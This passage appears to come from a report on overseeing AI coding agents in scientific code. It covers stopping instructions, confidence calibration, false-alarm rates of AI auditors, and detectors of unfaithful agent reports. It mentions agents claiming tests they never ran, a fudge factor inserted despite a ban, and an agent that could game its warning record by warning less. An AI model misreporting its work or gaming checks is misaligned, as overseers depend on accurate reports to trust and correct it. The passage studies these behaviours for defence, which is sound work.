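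Telling an agent to stop when in doubt may also make it stop when it should keep looking. When a bug was only partly fixed, the same instruction raised the share of cases in which Sonnet wrongly left the code alone from 71% to 81%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77% to 94%.

Instructions help less when an agent has misunderstood the problem. Mehta asked agents to explain the bug before editing, and in another trial to write a failing test first. Neither request noticeably changed the share of bugs they fixed. A written ban on fudge factors also did not keep the factor of 0.27 out of CLAX-PT. Software can enforce some rules instead, for example by rejecting any commit that changes a tolerance.

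Another measure that takes little effort is to ask an agent to look for bugs before it states its confidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount from them would have worked about as well.

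### Warnings that people will still read

An agent that warns about everything never misses an error, but scientists will soon stop reading its warnings. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) found that an AI auditor flagged 61.7% of defective scientific programs and 19.8% of correct ones in a single reading.

Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how common errors are. If 10 of 100 edits were faulty, the auditor would flag about 6 of them and about 18 of the 90 correct ones, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right. If 50 were faulty, about three quarters would be right.

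The wording of the task also made a large difference. When Dong combined eight readings and counted a program as flagged if any reading objected, the auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs. It sometimes objected that a program written for one step of a calculation did not solve the whole problem. After he rewrote the task to focus on the single step, false alarms fell to 36.0%, but detection of incorrect programs also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Some of the remaining alarms may have been justified, because the benchmark's tests are imperfect.

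A team can test its own agent's warnings by recording, for each one, whether someone then found a change beyond the tolerance. The team should also check a random sample of edits that came without a warning, because otherwise the agent could improve its record by warning less often.

Warnings about an agent's report can be more precise, because each claim can be checked against the session record. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. Such a detector could catch an agent's false claim that it ran a conservation test, but not a fault in a test that the agent did run.

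Teams can also use an agent's stated confidence only to decide which edits to check first. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but too high to read as a probability. A team with time to review ten edits a week could review the ten that the agent was least sure of. The ranking may be weak, though. In Kaddour and colleagues' standard review, Claude Opus 4.5 was more confident in a successful patch than in a failed one only about 55% of the time, while chance would give 50%.
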